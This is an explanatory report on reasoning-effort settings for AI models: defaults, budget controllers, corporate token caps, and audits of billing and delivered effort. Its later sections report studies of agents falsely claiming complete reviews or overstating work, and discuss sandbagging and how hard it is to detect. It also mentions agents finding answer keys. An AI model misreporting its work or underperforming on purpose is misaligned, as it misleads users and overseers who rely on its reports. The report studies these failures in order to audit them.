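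6. Count every cost. Start from the same spending total as in training, checked against the bill to expose any double counting. Add failed attempts and the time people spend waiting for and checking the work. Measure waiting time under normal conditions, because running hundreds of tests at once can slow them down.
7. Check the grader. Confirm that it graded every run, keep its actions separate from the agent's, and record which version of it produced each score. After changing the grader, regrade the old runs before comparing them with new ones, and look into any large change.
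8. Report easy, hard and impossible tasks separately. Give the success rate and the cost per success for each group. Read some of the successful runs as well as the failures, since an agent may have reached the right answer by guessing or by finding the answer key.

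## Setting defaults, budgets and stopping rules in use

A company that has tested a model at several effort levels still has to pick a default. Anthropic learned in spring 2026 that most users keep the default, and that some object strongly when it is too low.

### The Claude Code default

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with effort set to high by default. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The model also used a lot of their tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, and it made subscribers' usage limits last longer. On 4 March Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box in the program.

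Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a visible effort selector, and brought back a keyword that requests deeper reasoning, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff", after users said they would rather start with high effort and lower it for simple tasks.

Most users didn't complain, and it is hard to know what they wanted. Those who stayed on medium may have liked the speed or ignored the notices. The complaints may have come mostly from people with harder work, whose loss could have been large even though the average loss was small.

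Two other changes made it harder to tell what was happening. On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by clearing the model's old reasoning once. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. The bug also stopped the software from reusing cached text, which probably raised the cost overall. Anthropic believes the lost caching is why some users' limits ran out faster than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

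On 16 April Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Staff then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April. It has since promised broader tests and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

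### Suspicions of cost-cutting

Many users thought that Anthropic was saving computing power to their detriment. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported some grounds for this suspicion: the company had announced fewer multibillion-dollar data-centre deals than some rivals, suffered outages and tightened its limits at peak hours. Some of the accusations came from competitors.

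Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that Anthropic denied the lower default had anything to do with a shortage of computing power or with Mythos, a more powerful model it was testing. In its own account, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models.

The published evidence doesn't show whether the default was lowered to make subscribers' allowances last longer or to cut the provider's costs, since a lower default does both. But the lower default can't account for every complaint. An analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, found that in late February, before the default changed, Claude began to edit code after reading less of it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that some of the data had probably been misread, because Anthropic had hidden the model's full reasoning from users without reducing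 it. A research manager at Microsoft got sloppy work even with effort set to max.

Many users also said that Anthropic had not highlighted the change, while Cherny pointed to the dialog box as evidence that the company had told them clearly. Users could choose another level in Claude Code, but Nolan reported in mid-April that Pro subscribers using the desktop app or Cowork, another Anthropic agent, could not, so the default was effectively a limit for them.

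### Which defaults apply now

Medium effort is again the default on Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists the defaults in Claude Code as medium for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, xhigh for Opus 4.7, and high for the other models that have an effort setting. Claude Code selects Opus 5.5 on most plans, so a typical new user starts at medium.

Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 at medium matches or beats its predecessor, Opus 5, at high on coding and office work, and that it tends to think more than Opus 5 at any given level. The medium default is therefore not simply a return to the March policy. For the same reason, an older general effort setting in a user's settings file doesn't carry over to Opus 5.5. A user who chose high there will start at medium and has to select high again to use it.

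Defaults also vary between products. For developers who call the models directly, the default effort is medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and high on most others, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, so Sonnet 5.5 apparently defaults to higher effort there than in Claude Code. In the Claude app, the menu marks each model's default. A business's administrator can remove levels or choose the one that new chats start on, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*.

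Administrators can cap effort in Claude Code too. The menu then leaves out levels above the cap, and if a user types one anyway, the program runs at the cap. In an interactive session, it records the warning only in a debugging log. A user could therefore ask for max effort and not notice that the program is running at medium.

A lower default also moves some work to the user. At low effort, Claude tends to ask for more context rather than use tokens to find it, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. This suits a user who is watching the work, but an agent running overnight may stop at its first question.

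### Letting software choose for each message

One default can't suit both a greeting and a difficult proof. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it tried to solve this problem with a router, a program that assigns each message to one of several models. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, describes fast models for ordinary questions and slower reasoning models for hard ones. The router replaced a long menu of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a "very confusing mess".

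After GPT-5 launched, users complained that they had lost control and the older models they liked, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. Early users also reported basic mistakes in mathematics and logic, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly*. Part of the cause was that the switching system had been down for much of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to an OpenAI update reproduced in Willison (2025).

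OpenAI promised to adjust how the router chose between models, show more clearly which model was answering and make it easier to request reasoning manually. It also let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o, the previous main model. ChatGPT has since kept manual controls, such as the Extended thinking setting.

The complaints are weak evidence against routing in general, because people were judging a router that had partly failed. They do show why routing errors are hard on users. Someone who gets a poor answer from a model they chose can try a stronger one, but with a hidden router they can't tell whether the strong model failed or never received the question. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, told Goldman that routing is hard to do well but has economic advantages, such as letting providers keep using older models for facts that rarely change.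 A router that names the model it used and offers a retry at higher effort would keep most of the savings and let users recover from routing errors.

### Rationing effort during a task

A router usually sets the level of effort before the work starts, while a controller can adjust it during the work, when there is more evidence of how hard the task is.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, built an agent that explores a tree of possible lines of inquiry to answer questions that take several searches. The same model proposes each step and then scores how much it helped. It scores the individual step rather than all its work so far because models tend to be overconfident when they score the whole. The agent tries something different if a step adds nothing, goes deeper if it helps, and writes an answer once the score passes a threshold.

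The remaining budget determines how adventurous the search is. Let *r* be the share of the budget that is left, counting whichever of searches and tokens is scarcer. The controller picks a branch with

probability proportional to (branch score)^(1/*r*)

Suppose one branch scores 0.8 and another 0.4. The agent picks the better branch 67% of the time with the whole budget left, 80% with half left, 94% with a quarter left, and 99.9% with a tenth left. If the searches or tokens are about to run out and the agent has no answer yet, the controller makes it write one from the most promising branch.

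With at most five searches, a 20-billion-parameter model using the controller answered 33.8% of questions exactly right. Majority voting over independent attempts got 19.4% with five searches and 33.4% with twenty, so the controller matched it with a quarter of the search budget. Most of the benefit came from the scoring and the budget rule. At a middle budget, majority voting got 26.8%, an unguided tree 21.5%, a tree with scores 30.9% and the full controller 38.8%.

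This controller manages a budget that somebody else has to set. It normally keeps searching until the budget is gone, even after finding an answer, so it saves money only if the limit is low. With the other model tested, extra budget eventually stopped helping because the model couldn't combine everything it had found. The limits count only searches and output tokens, not the text that the model rereads. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough budget will very probably produce an answer, but they don't prove that the answer will be right.

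Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, added a comparison of costs and benefits at each step. Their agent can search, split the question into parts or answer. The controller gives each option the score

(expected progress + clues from the search so far − budget penalty) / cost

with negative scores raised to zero. The clues include signs that the agent is going in circles or is about to answer too early. As the budget shrinks, the penalty on searching and splitting grows.

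Suppose, with invented numbers, that searching has an expected benefit of 0.6 and takes one unit of effort, while answering has an expected benefit of 0.4 and takes none. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of effort, searching scores 0.5 and answering 0.4, so the agent searches. With a penalty of 0.3, searching scores only 0.3, so the agent answers. A final check corrects small errors, such as a "yes" that should be "no", and leaves the answer unchanged when the evidence is unclear.

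In one timing test, the new controller averaged 15.2 seconds per question, 27% less than the tree search's 20.9. With one model, it scored higher than the tree search in 15 of 16 combinations of question set and budget. The budget penalty mattered most, since without it the average score for overlap with the correct answer fell from about 0.52 to 0.38, slightly below the tree search. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Fang and colleagues report gains of 6% to 18% over the tree search, but the gains calculated from their table of scores are larger.

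The advantage shrank with larger budgets, where a rival method that tracks its budget often did as well or better. Results were mixed on the largest open model. On two of the four question sets, a middle budget sometimes gave better answers than the largest. The controller also can't make up for a search that has found the wrong documents. The jobs were very small, with one to three searches and at most 500 output tokens, so the results are little evidence of how the controller would work in an agent that runs for hours.

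Developers can also save money before a task begins by choosing cheaper components. *Efficient Agents* (2025) did this on GAIA, a test of general assistants whose questions require tools and several steps. Its agent kept 96.7% of the performance of OWL, an open-source agent system, and cut the cost per task from 39.8 to 22.8 cents. Over 100 tasks, that saves $17 but loses nearly two correct answers, so the saving isn't worthwhile if each correct answer is worth more than about $10.

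### How organisations met large bills

Many companies first encouraged their staff to use as much AI as possible, and some ranked employees by the tokens they used, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, relays an Nvidia vice president's statement that computing for the executive's team cost far more than its employees did, and a report that Uber's engineers had already used up the company's 2026 AI budget. By June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting AI use and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, according to Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*.

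The limits vary widely. *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (Business of GTM, 2026) covers Salesforce's rules for its sales, customer success and services staff. *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of Uber's rules, and *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) describes Accenture's, based on an internal announcement Cox saw.

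| Company | Limit per employee | How to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | $100, $500 or $1,000 a month, depending on role | A manager approves up to 20% extra; up to three times the limit needs a business case; anything above that needs a senior executive and the finance department |
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each coding tool | The employee applies for an exception |
| Accenture | $29 a month from central funds for Claude, with a larger allowance on premium plans | The employee finds a project or team to pay |

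Other companies set daily or weekly spending limits. Coinbase caps some staff at between $500 and $5,000 a week, and Apple cut the limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 a day, according to Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026).

Salesforce also warns employees as they approach their limit. In its memo, the company says a pilot team was well under budget by the second month "with no drop in output", but Business of GTM's account gives no output figures. The caps don't cover the company's largest AI expense. Its chief executive expected to spend about $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026, mostly for coding, while according to the memo, even heavy users among the staff it covers typically spend less than $100 a month.

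Besides setting caps, Uber improved caching, changed the default models and showed engineers their AI costs by the hour, according to 中财网's *优步数月烧完2026 AI预算 CTO称Tokenmaxxing时代结束* (2026). The article reports that the number of employees using the most advanced tools grew fourfold while total spending did not rise. If that is right, spending per user fell by about three quarters, though the new users may have been light users. Uber's technology chief credits engineering more than budget control, but the company did both at about the same time, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

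Some Accenture employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month on Claude. After the change, they looked for projects they could charge for their usage or tried to move to a premium plan, and one reported losing access altogether. The company disputes that it has put a firm limit on access to AI tools.

### The case against rationing

In *Our AI agent experience*, Cohen (2026) and the robotics chairman Joe Mohen argue that companies should look at the cost of finished work rather than each employee's token use. In their main example, an agency quoted $60,000 for a website, but three employees with no experience built one in three days for a few hundred dollars in tokens. They also argue that overspending is easier to correct than falling behind competitors.

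A flat limit also gives heavy users too little and casual users too much, as Neely (2026) points out in *Govern AI value, not the token allowance*. Accenture has found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows account for most of the bill in nearly every deployment it examined, and some of those heavy users may be the most productive.

Approvals also cost money. An employee with Salesforce's $100 limit needs a manager's consent to spend another $20. If the manager's time costs $120 an hour, ten minutes on the request also costs $20. Accenture has reported that some of its environments get hundreds of requests a day to lift individual limits.

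These arguments work better against low, flat caps than against limits in general. Cohen and Mohen chose successful examples from their own companies, and the price of the website leaves out nine days of staff time. Most people can't guess what an afternoon's use will cost, and an agent stuck in a loop can waste money without anybody noticing. A generous monthly limit can catch that sort of accident. A per-job limit works better for deciding whether a particular job deserves another $10, because the person who wants the result can compare the cost with what the result is worth.

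### Running a long task within a limit

To limit the cost of a whole job, developers need software that adds up the cost of every request. The output cap in Anthropic's API isn't enough, because it applies to each request separately and an agent may make hundreds. The software should also stop the agent from starting a step that the remaining budget can't cover.

Suppose a property manager wants an agent to list every break date, renewal deadline and rent review in 60 leases. The agent should start with a small sample, since models tend to underestimate their own costs. It reads four leases for $1. At that rate all 60 would cost $15, and the report would add $2, for a total of $17. Because the sample is small, the agent gives a range of $15 to $25.

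The manager agrees to a limit of $20. They settle three other things before the work starts:

- The agent keeps $2 for the report, which leaves $18 for reading.
- It takes the leases in order of expiry, soonest first, and saves the results for each one before opening the next.
- It checks its progress at $5, $10 and $15, but interrupts the manager only if the forecast exceeds the limit.

The first 20 leases are simple. The later ones have amendments and cost twice as much to read. The forecast in the table adds the money already spent, the cost of reading the remaining leases at the recent cost per lease, and $2 for the report.

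| Spent | Leases finished | Recent cost per lease | Forecast total | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20 | 25 cents | $17 | Records the figures and continues |
| $10 | 30 | 50 cents | $27 | Asks the manager for a decision |
| $15 | 40 | 50 cents | $27 | Has no reply, so continues within the limit |
| $18 | 46 | 50 cents | $27 | Stops reading and writes the report |

The request at $10 should be short enough for the manager to answer from a phone. The agent explains that the later leases are longer than those in the sample, that $20 will cover about 46 of the 60 leases, and that all 60 will probably cost $27. If the remaining leases are a mix of simple and complicated ones, the total could be nearer $22. The manager can raise the limit, accept 46 leases, or have the agent look only for break dates in the rest.

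The agent should also recommend one of these. If each unread lease has a one in 1,000 chance of hiding a deadline that would cost the company $5,000, reading it is worth $5 and costs 50 cents. The agent should therefore recommend raising the limit, but it is not allowed to do so itself. Asking at the halfway point gives the manager time to change the plan, which a warning near the limit would not.

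In this case the manager is in meetings all day and doesn't reply. The agent stops reading at $18 and uses the last $2 to write up what it has. It begins the report by stating that it has read 46 of the 60 leases, then names the other 14 and says that finishing them would cost about $7. It then lists the dates from the 46 leases and marks any doubtful ones. Because the agent started with the leases that expire soonest, the manager can act on the most urgent dates straight away.

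If the manager approves the extra money the next morning, the agent can continue from lease 47 instead of starting again, which would cost $27. It should work from the saved results rather than the whole conversation, because the cached copy of the conversation will probably have expired and rereading it all would cost full price.

Some jobs are harder to divide into usable stages. An agent writing software can save a working version at each checkpoint, with a list of what is missing, but a half-finished database transfer may be worse than none. Before an agent begins a step like that transfer, it should have enough money left to complete or undo it. If it doesn't, it should ask while stopping is still harmless.

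## Auditing the effort that was delivered

The property manager has a $20 bill and a report on 46 leases. The bill may charge for reasoning that never took place, or the agent may not have read all 46 leases. Even if the bill and the report are accurate, a different level of effort might have served the manager better. Each of these possibilities needs a separate audit with its own evidence.

### Testing for a changed effort setting

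A buyer sees the answer, the token count and how long the model took, but usually little or none of the reasoning, so the buyer has to trust the count. Even a good answer doesn't show how much effort went into it, because effort, like a mechanic's work, is a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after they receive it.

Buying through a reseller adds another risk, because the reseller relays requests and answers and can change the effort setting, the token count or the timing on the way. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, changed the effort setting on requests to several providers. Every request succeeded, with no sign of which level the model had used. Like providers, resellers profit from reducing effort when they charge a flat price and from increasing it when they add a markup to each token.

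A test published in November 2026 relies only on the assistant's answers. The auditor sends the same puzzle twice, once at the effort the customer pays for and once at low effort, in random order. Many of the puzzles are positions in Nim, a game of taking stones from heaps, and the assistant has to find a winning move. Each pair of requests uses new numbers, and a program marks both answers.

If the reseller secretly runs both requests at the same effort level, the two answers come from the same process, so either is equally likely to be better. If the reseller respects the setting, the paid answer should be the better one more often. The auditor assumes the reseller is cheating until the results make that implausible.

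The evidence grows like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a fraction *f* of it on the paid answer each time. A win multiplies the money by 1 + *f*, a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, and a tie changes nothing. Averaged over all values of *f*, the money after *s* wins and *l* losses is

*E* = ∫₀¹ (1 + *f*)^*s* (1 − *f*)^*l* d*f*

With a fair coin, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%, so the auditor certifies the setting when *E* reaches 20. Six straight wins bring *E* to 18.1, and seven bring it to 31.9. One loss raises the number of wins needed from seven to ten.

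The test worked on 20 of 27 models. Several needed only seven pairs, but Claude Sonnet 5 needed 104 on a day when it did unusually well at low effort. An audit cost at most 20 cents for 13 of the models and $3.70 for the most expensive, Claude Opus 5.5. On a reseller that the researchers built, the test certified every honest service and 3.7% of the downgraded ones.

Auditing doesn't work on models that reason as much at low effort as at high when a problem is hard. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got the same result at both levels in 29 of 30 pairs. GPT-6 Astra and four other models also showed too little difference to audit. Claude Fable 5.2 used about 11,000 tokens at low effort and 22,000 at high on one counting problem, but an audit would have cost over $10. Buyers of these models would lose little from a secret downgrade on such puzzles. They might lose more on writing or analysis, which a program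 can't easily mark.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 89 audits on seven commercial resellers and certified 69. Of the 20 failures, nine looked like downgrades and 11 like upgrades. Six of the seven resellers failed at least once. One reseller charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as another that ran it properly.

A failed audit doesn't prove cheating, because the 5% limit applies only to the chance of certifying a cheat. The evidence for one supposed upgrade is scores of 90% at the paid effort and 72% at low effort, compared with 95% and 67% on an honest connection, and those differences could be chance. A pass shows only that the paid effort beat low effort that day. The customer may still have received less than the full level, and a provider that redefined "high" for everyone could also pass.

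### Checking the token count

Billing by the token also gives a provider a reason to overstate the count. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider could report four and double the price. They prove that the only way to remove this incentive is to make each token's price proportional to its number of characters. That would help with visible text, but customers can't count the characters in hidden reasoning.

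In October 2025, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, proposed a test for such misreporting. For each answer, an auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would normally take to write that text. If *D* is the reported count minus this estimate, the evidence *M* starts at 1 and changes by

*M* ← *M*(1 + *λD*)

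Here λ is a small weight, not the price of effort. For an honest provider, the differences average zero. The auditor flags the provider when *M* passes 20, which happens to an honest provider at most 5% of the time. A score of 20 therefore counts against the provider, unlike in the effort test, where it clears the reseller.

With a weight of 0.07 and one extra token per answer, *M* grows by about 7% with each answer and should pass 20 after roughly 45 answers. In simulations with small open models, the test detected misreporting within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest provider. But the auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, which the maker of a closed model might grant only if a regulator required it. The test also covers only text the auditor can see.

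In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models to estimate the length of hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. One model's estimates were within 33% of the true length for 88% of general questions, but for only 58% to 64% of questions in coding, medicine and mathematics. Its estimate of the total length over a whole set of questions was off by 5% to 17%. The method could therefore reveal a large overcharge across thousands of requests, but it can't settle a dispute about a single request. It also depends on the provider releasing genuine examples of its models' reasoning.

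*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) reports behaviour consistent with token inflation in seven of 15 commercial services. *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that dishonest providers can defeat some token audits.

Input is easier to check, because customers know what they sent. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent identical requests to 20 resellers and to the official services. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's official price, 60,000 extra tokens would add 60 cents to every request. The researchers could also see their account balances at six resellers, all of which charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported. One of the six had reported extra tokens and charged for them, so a customer who checked only the arithmetic on the bill would have found no error. The extra tokens may be instructions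 that the reseller adds, in which case it should tell its customers.

### Signed receipts

An auditor could check the bill call by call if the companies involved cooperated. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for doing this in services where a broker sends each call to a provider.

1. The user signs an authorisation listing the permitted models, the pricing rules and a spending limit.
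2. The broker and the provider both sign a record of each call that the provider accepts.
3. The provider issues a receipt that ties the call to its token counts and its charge.
4. An auditor matches each accepted call to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill.

Suppose an agent makes a three-cent call to draft a summary and a five-cent call to check it. A dishonest broker could bill the five-cent receipt twice and leave out the three-cent one. Both entries would have valid signatures and add up correctly to ten cents, but the auditor would find that the drafting call had no receipt.

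The system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request and rejected all 1,600 attacks in one set of tests. A signature shows who reported a count, but not that the count is right. To prove the count, the provider would have to run the model on protected hardware that can certify what it ran, or supply a mathematical proof. The system also can't detect a call if nobody submits a record of it.

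### Comparing the report with the log

An accurate bill doesn't show what the agent did with the tokens. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. Even so, the agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it falsely claimed that the review was complete. It didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%.

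Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew to keep looking. The researchers designed the five tasks to demand thoroughness, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

False claims are common in real projects too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from developers' own sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. Often the agent had done real work but overstated it. One agent tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the real program and told the user it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. In a separate set of cases where users had challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average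 of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent activity.

Developers of these models report similar problems. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model), describes Claude Mythos 5 skipping checks that took almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In 2025, OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it began rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

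A good score on one honesty test may not carry over to another. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, cites the June card's 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Claude Fable 5, which the same card covers, gave misleading reports in 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews.

To check a report, an auditor searches the log for the action that would support each factual claim. The action must concern the right document and version, and cover everything claimed. Here is an invented example based on the lease job.

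| Claim in the report | What the log shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I read 46 leases in full" | The agent opened 46 files, but the tool cut off nine of them after ten pages | False: it read 37 in full |
| "I checked every break date twice" | It reopened 12 leases | False for the other 34 |
| "Lease 31 has no break clause" | It searched for the word "break" and didn't read the rest | Unsupported: the lease may say "early termination" |
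| "The dates come from the current leases" | For lease 8, it opened a version that an amendment has since replaced | False for lease 8 |

Software can do part of this. The detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were justified. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to find such claims. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that links each claim to the actions and files behind it, so a reviewer can go straight to the evidence. A false claim isn't necessarily a lie. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that logs record what happened, but not necessarily what the agent believed when it wrote the report.

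### Why sandbagging is harder to detect

An auditor can tell from a log that an agent never opened a file, but not whether it could have reasoned better about the files it did open. Anthropic's constitution forbids sandbagging, but an auditor can recognise it only by knowing what the model can do, which *Propensities Please* (2026) notes may be unknown.

Psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss look for scores below chance. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each gets about 25 right, so a score of ten suggests that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this method on small models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the right answers, so the method could miss their underperformance.

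Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. That is mildly reassuring, but monitoring can miss things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Rerunning a sample at higher effort

An assistant can deliver the effort the customer paid for, report it honestly and still do too little or too much. An auditor can check for this by rerunning some of the tasks at another effort level and counting new errors as well as corrected ones. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh effort on 89 command-line tasks. The model solved five tasks it had failed before, but failed eight it had solved. Chance could explain these reversals, since they ran each task only once per level.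 The increase in cost was clearer, with the highest level costing up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every level.

Suppose a company reviews 20,000 contracts a month at medium effort, for 30 cents each. An auditor picks 200 finished reviews at random and reruns them at high effort, for 90 cents each. The rerun uses the original files and can't send emails or change records. The two reviews differ on 22 contracts. A lawyer who doesn't know which review is which finds that the high-effort review was right on 14, the medium-effort review was right on four and both were wrong on four.

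The auditor then estimates what each error would have cost, allowing for the chance that somebody would have caught it in time.

| Contracts | Number | Errors corrected | New errors | Net saving | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth over $10,000 | 40 | One at $600, three at $40 | None | $720 | $24 |
| Others | 160 | One at $40, nine at $5 | One at $40, three at $5 | $30 | $96 |
| All | 200 | 14 | 4 | $750 | $120 |

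High effort seems worthwhile overall, but on the smaller contracts it costs $96 to save $30. The company should use high effort only on the large contracts, and could rerun some of the smaller ones at low effort to see whether medium effort is worth its price. If customers have to wait for the result, the auditor should add the cost of the delay.

Most of the saving on large contracts comes from one $600 error. With one such error in 200 reviews, the true rate could plausibly be from one in 8,000 to one in 36. But even without that error, high effort saves $120 on the large contracts for $24.

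The results could also be luck. If effort made no difference, high effort would still win at least 14 of the 18 decided cases about 1.5% of the time. It won all four of the large contracts, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The auditor should therefore rerun more of those.

The sample needs to be random. If the auditor reran only the reviews that customers had complained about, even a second run at medium effort would look like an improvement, because it would correct some mistakes by chance. The lawyer should also read some of the 178 reviews on which the versions agree, since both may have missed the same clause, an error that more effort may not fix.

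The reruns cost $180. Checking them costs another $2,600 if the lawyer charges $300 an hour and spends ten minutes on each of the 22 disagreements and on each of 30 agreements. But if a fifth of the company's contracts are large, using high effort on them would save a net $9,600 a month, even without counting the $600 error.

### What each party can check

Some of these checks need information that only another party has. When Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, for example, users couldn't tell whether the cause was a lower default effort setting or a software bug. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) argues that buyers purchase a dated contract covering the model served, the effort setting, the output limit and the price. In Moon's tests, requesting high effort from Claude Sonnet 5 cost about a cent more per call than leaving the setting out, so buyers need to know what happens when they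 leave it blank.

| Party | What it can check | What it needs others to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whether each request ran at the chosen level, whether the token counts are right, and how quality changes between levels | From developers and users: which answers were wrong and what the errors cost |
| Developer | Whether a reseller changed the setting or added input tokens, whether reports match the logs, and whether another effort level would serve customers better | From the provider or reseller: the model and effort level actually used, a token count for each call, the meaning of a blank setting, and dated notice of any change |
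| User | Whether a few claims in the report are true, and whether a second run at higher effort changes the answer | From the developer: the effort level, any limit on the work, and a readable log of what the agent opened, ran and skipped |

A log is most useful if it includes the agent's instructions, every action with its result, and the final output. Even without a log, a user can learn a lot by checking a few items at random. If the agent got a fifth of the lease dates wrong, checking five dates at random against the leases would reveal at least one mistake about 67% of the time, and checking ten would do so about 89% of the time.
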